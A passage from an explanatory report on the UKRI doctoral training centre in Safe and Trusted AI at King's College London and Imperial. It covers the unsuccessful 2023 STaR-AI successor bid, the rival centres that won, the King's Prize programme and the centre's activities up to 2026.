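The team repeated STAI's case for symbolic AI and added that explicit models give people and software a shared vocabulary. STAI CDT describes a programme focused on symbolic techniques, but STaR-AI would have trained every student in symbolic methods, data-driven methods, and hybrid systems that combine them.

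In shielding, one example of a hybrid method, software checks each action a learning program chooses against a model of the program's surroundings and blocks the action if the model predicts danger. The learning program can handle situations that nobody wrote rules for, while the shield provides some assurance about safety. That assurance depends on the model's accuracy, so hybrid methods reduce the old weakness of symbolic AI without removing it. Alexander Goodall, a STAI student, presented a paper on shielding at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023, according to STAI CDT.

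In *Reimagining AI Futures*, a King's College London article for general readers, Black argues that a hybrid could be large enough to be useful and still open to verification. Black adds that it might use less energy, because it would need less training on large datasets. Black presents these as promising possibilities and gives no example of a system that has achieved them.

The change was smaller for STAI's researchers than the new title suggests, because many of STAI's students had applied symbolic methods to neural networks and other learned systems from the first cohort on. The bid would have made that combination part of the core training.

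The plans for law, social science and recruitment were a bigger departure from STAI. STAI already taught ethics and responsible innovation, but normally expected applicants to have a first-class degree in computer science or a related discipline. STaR-AI would have offered personal training plans so that people without a computer science background could join. Supervision teams would have come from several disciplines, and students would have learned about areas where AI is used, including finance and logistics. King's was moving closer to the approach of the University of Bath, which in 2018 had proposed to train social scientists and policy experts alongside engineers.

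The published summary gives no student numbers and names no partners. Among the competitors, the University of York promised 60 students, and the University of Edinburgh listed 16 partners, including DeepMind, Microsoft and the BBC. However, each summary is only about a page long, and King's and Imperial may have included these details in the outline itself.

### The result

Panels met on 25 and 26 April 2023 and put STaR-AI through to the full stage. STaR-AI was not among the 12 winners UKRI announced on the eve of the AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November.

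UKRI's lists do not show whether King's and Imperial submitted a full proposal, and UKRI gave no reasons for its choices. If all 32 invited teams submitted one, about 38% won, compared with 43% in 2018.

The bid's theme does not seem to have been a handicap in itself. Six of the 32 titles refer to safety, dependability, trust or responsibility, and three of those six bids won.

York's winning bid, SAINTS, was the closest to STAI in subject. It is about "lifelong" safety assurance for autonomous systems, which means keeping a system safe after people have started using it. A proof that a system was safe at release may no longer apply once developers retrain the software or users change their behaviour as they learn what it can do. York gave the example of a cancer screening service that has to adapt to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge without putting patients at risk.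 York therefore planned to train its students with safety regulators and end users as well as industry. It was still recruiting funded students for September 2026, according to SAINTS CDT's *UKRI AI CDT in Safe AI Systems (SAINTS)*.

Edinburgh won a centre in responsible and trustworthy natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It planned to train at least 50 students in the technology and in its social, legal and design problems. Heriot-Watt University, partnered with Edinburgh, won a centre for dependable robots. York and Heriot-Watt work on particular kinds of machine and Edinburgh on a particular kind of software, whereas STaR-AI was built around a way of making AI systems in general safer.

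Imperial won its centre in digital healthcare, a subject close to that of its 2019 centre for AI in healthcare. It kept a UKRI-funded AI centre of its own but lost the chance to extend the one it shared with King's. Swansea had also hoped to continue its existing centre, but it is not on the list of winners.

### The King's Prize programme

King's has since given the bid's name to its own programme, the King's Prize Doctoral Programme in Safe, Trusted and Responsible Artificial Intelligence. The university describes it as "building on the success" of STAI. The supervisors come from its departments of Informatics and Digital Humanities and its Dickson Poon School of Law. The university does not mention any role for Imperial.

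The programme keeps much of the breadth that Black's team proposed in 2023. It accepts applicants from many fields and assigns each student supervisors from more than one discipline. Some students develop technical methods, such as new ways to verify that a system is safe. Others study topics such as AI's effect on work or how people and AI systems can collaborate. King's no longer singles out symbolic AI, which was the basis of STAI and half of the technical training in the 2023 bid.

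King's does not state when the programme began, how many places it has, how many intakes it plans or who pays for them. The name suggests that the university funds it, perhaps with help from donors or partners. Funding a programme as large as STAI this way would be expensive. At the London rate for 2024/25, ten students would need about £850,000 in stipends over four years, before fees and research expenses.

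### STAI after its last funded cohort

STAI continued to recruit a few aligned students, whom its own grant does not fund. For October 2024 it offered at least three general studentships at King's, with an expected stipend of £21,237 a year. Another studentship came from EPSRC and the telecoms company BT through the Industrial CASE scheme, and paid £2,000 a year more. The centre allowed up to 30% of a cohort to be international students, whereas in 2019 it had advertised only one place for them.

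The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI advertised another aligned studentship, to start in June 2025, on a project called Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies. The project develops ways for people outside the AI industry to check systems for harm. If the studentship lasts four years, it will end in June 2029, more than a year after the latest possible end of STAI's grant. King's would then need other money to continue the shared training for this student until the studentship ends.

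King's College London put STAI's size at more than 60 PhD students across five cohorts in its advert for the same post, *Participatory auditing of AI assistants for article generation*. That figure probably includes some who had finished or were about to, because the first two cohorts had already passed their four years. STAI's first graduate, Patrick Henriksen, had defended a thesis in 2023 on verifying and repairing neural networks.

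By late 2026 the centre was much smaller. The 20 students who entered in 2023 were in their fourth year. If the 2024 and 2025 studentships were all filled and nobody left, at least five aligned students had joined since, bringing the total to about 25. Part-time students and those from earlier cohorts still writing their theses would add to that number. The centre has not given a total in its news for 2026.

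STAI has continued to hold events with fewer students. The 2025 summer school took place at Imperial from 14 to 16 July and had over 60 participants, according to STAI CDT's *Safe and Trusted AI Summer School* (2025). STAI organised it with another UKRI centre, which focuses on machine intelligence for nano-electronic devices. The programme included talks on mathematical methods for making AI safer and on evaluating large language models, as well as a tutorial on how these models work. Francesco Belardinelli, a member of the STaR-AI bid team and by then STAI's deputy director, chaired the event.

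Students also went on a two-day retreat that month at Cumberland Lodge. The programme lead for UKRI's AI centres at EPSRC spoke there on a panel about future opportunities (STAI CDT, 2025). In October STAI helped to organise a conference in Bath for students from several UKRI centres. Caitlin Bentley and Martim Brandão were among the STAI co-directors there (STAI CDT, 2025). Both had been on the STaR-AI team, which had planned the successor centre.

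The centre was still running activities in April 2026, when second- and third-year students spent three days drafting research proposals on AI safety in communications (STAI CDT, 2026). Some looked at the risks that chatbots pose to young people, and one group looked at safety features that may stop working when developers compress an AI application to run on a phone. The judges included a representative of Ofcom, the communications regulator. The second-year students were probably all aligned students, since they would normally have started after the last funded intake.

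STAI and the King's Department of Informatics held a joint showcase on 10 June. More than 200 industry partners attended, according to STAI CDT (2026), though some may have come mainly for the department. The centre expects to hold another showcase in 2027.

Black was still director at the July 2026 retreat, where six former students talked about their careers. STAI CDT (2026) reported that one had worked in a start-up, another had led research funded by the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and a third had obtained postdoctoral funding from the UK AI Security Institute. The centre chose the speakers, so they may not be typical of its graduates.

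STAI's news list up to July 2026 includes no extension of the grant or new award from UKRI. *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI)*, an entry in the national directory of research centres Mapping the Arts and Humanities, still listed the centre as active on 5 October 2026, with UKRI funding only for the five cohorts beginning in 2019.
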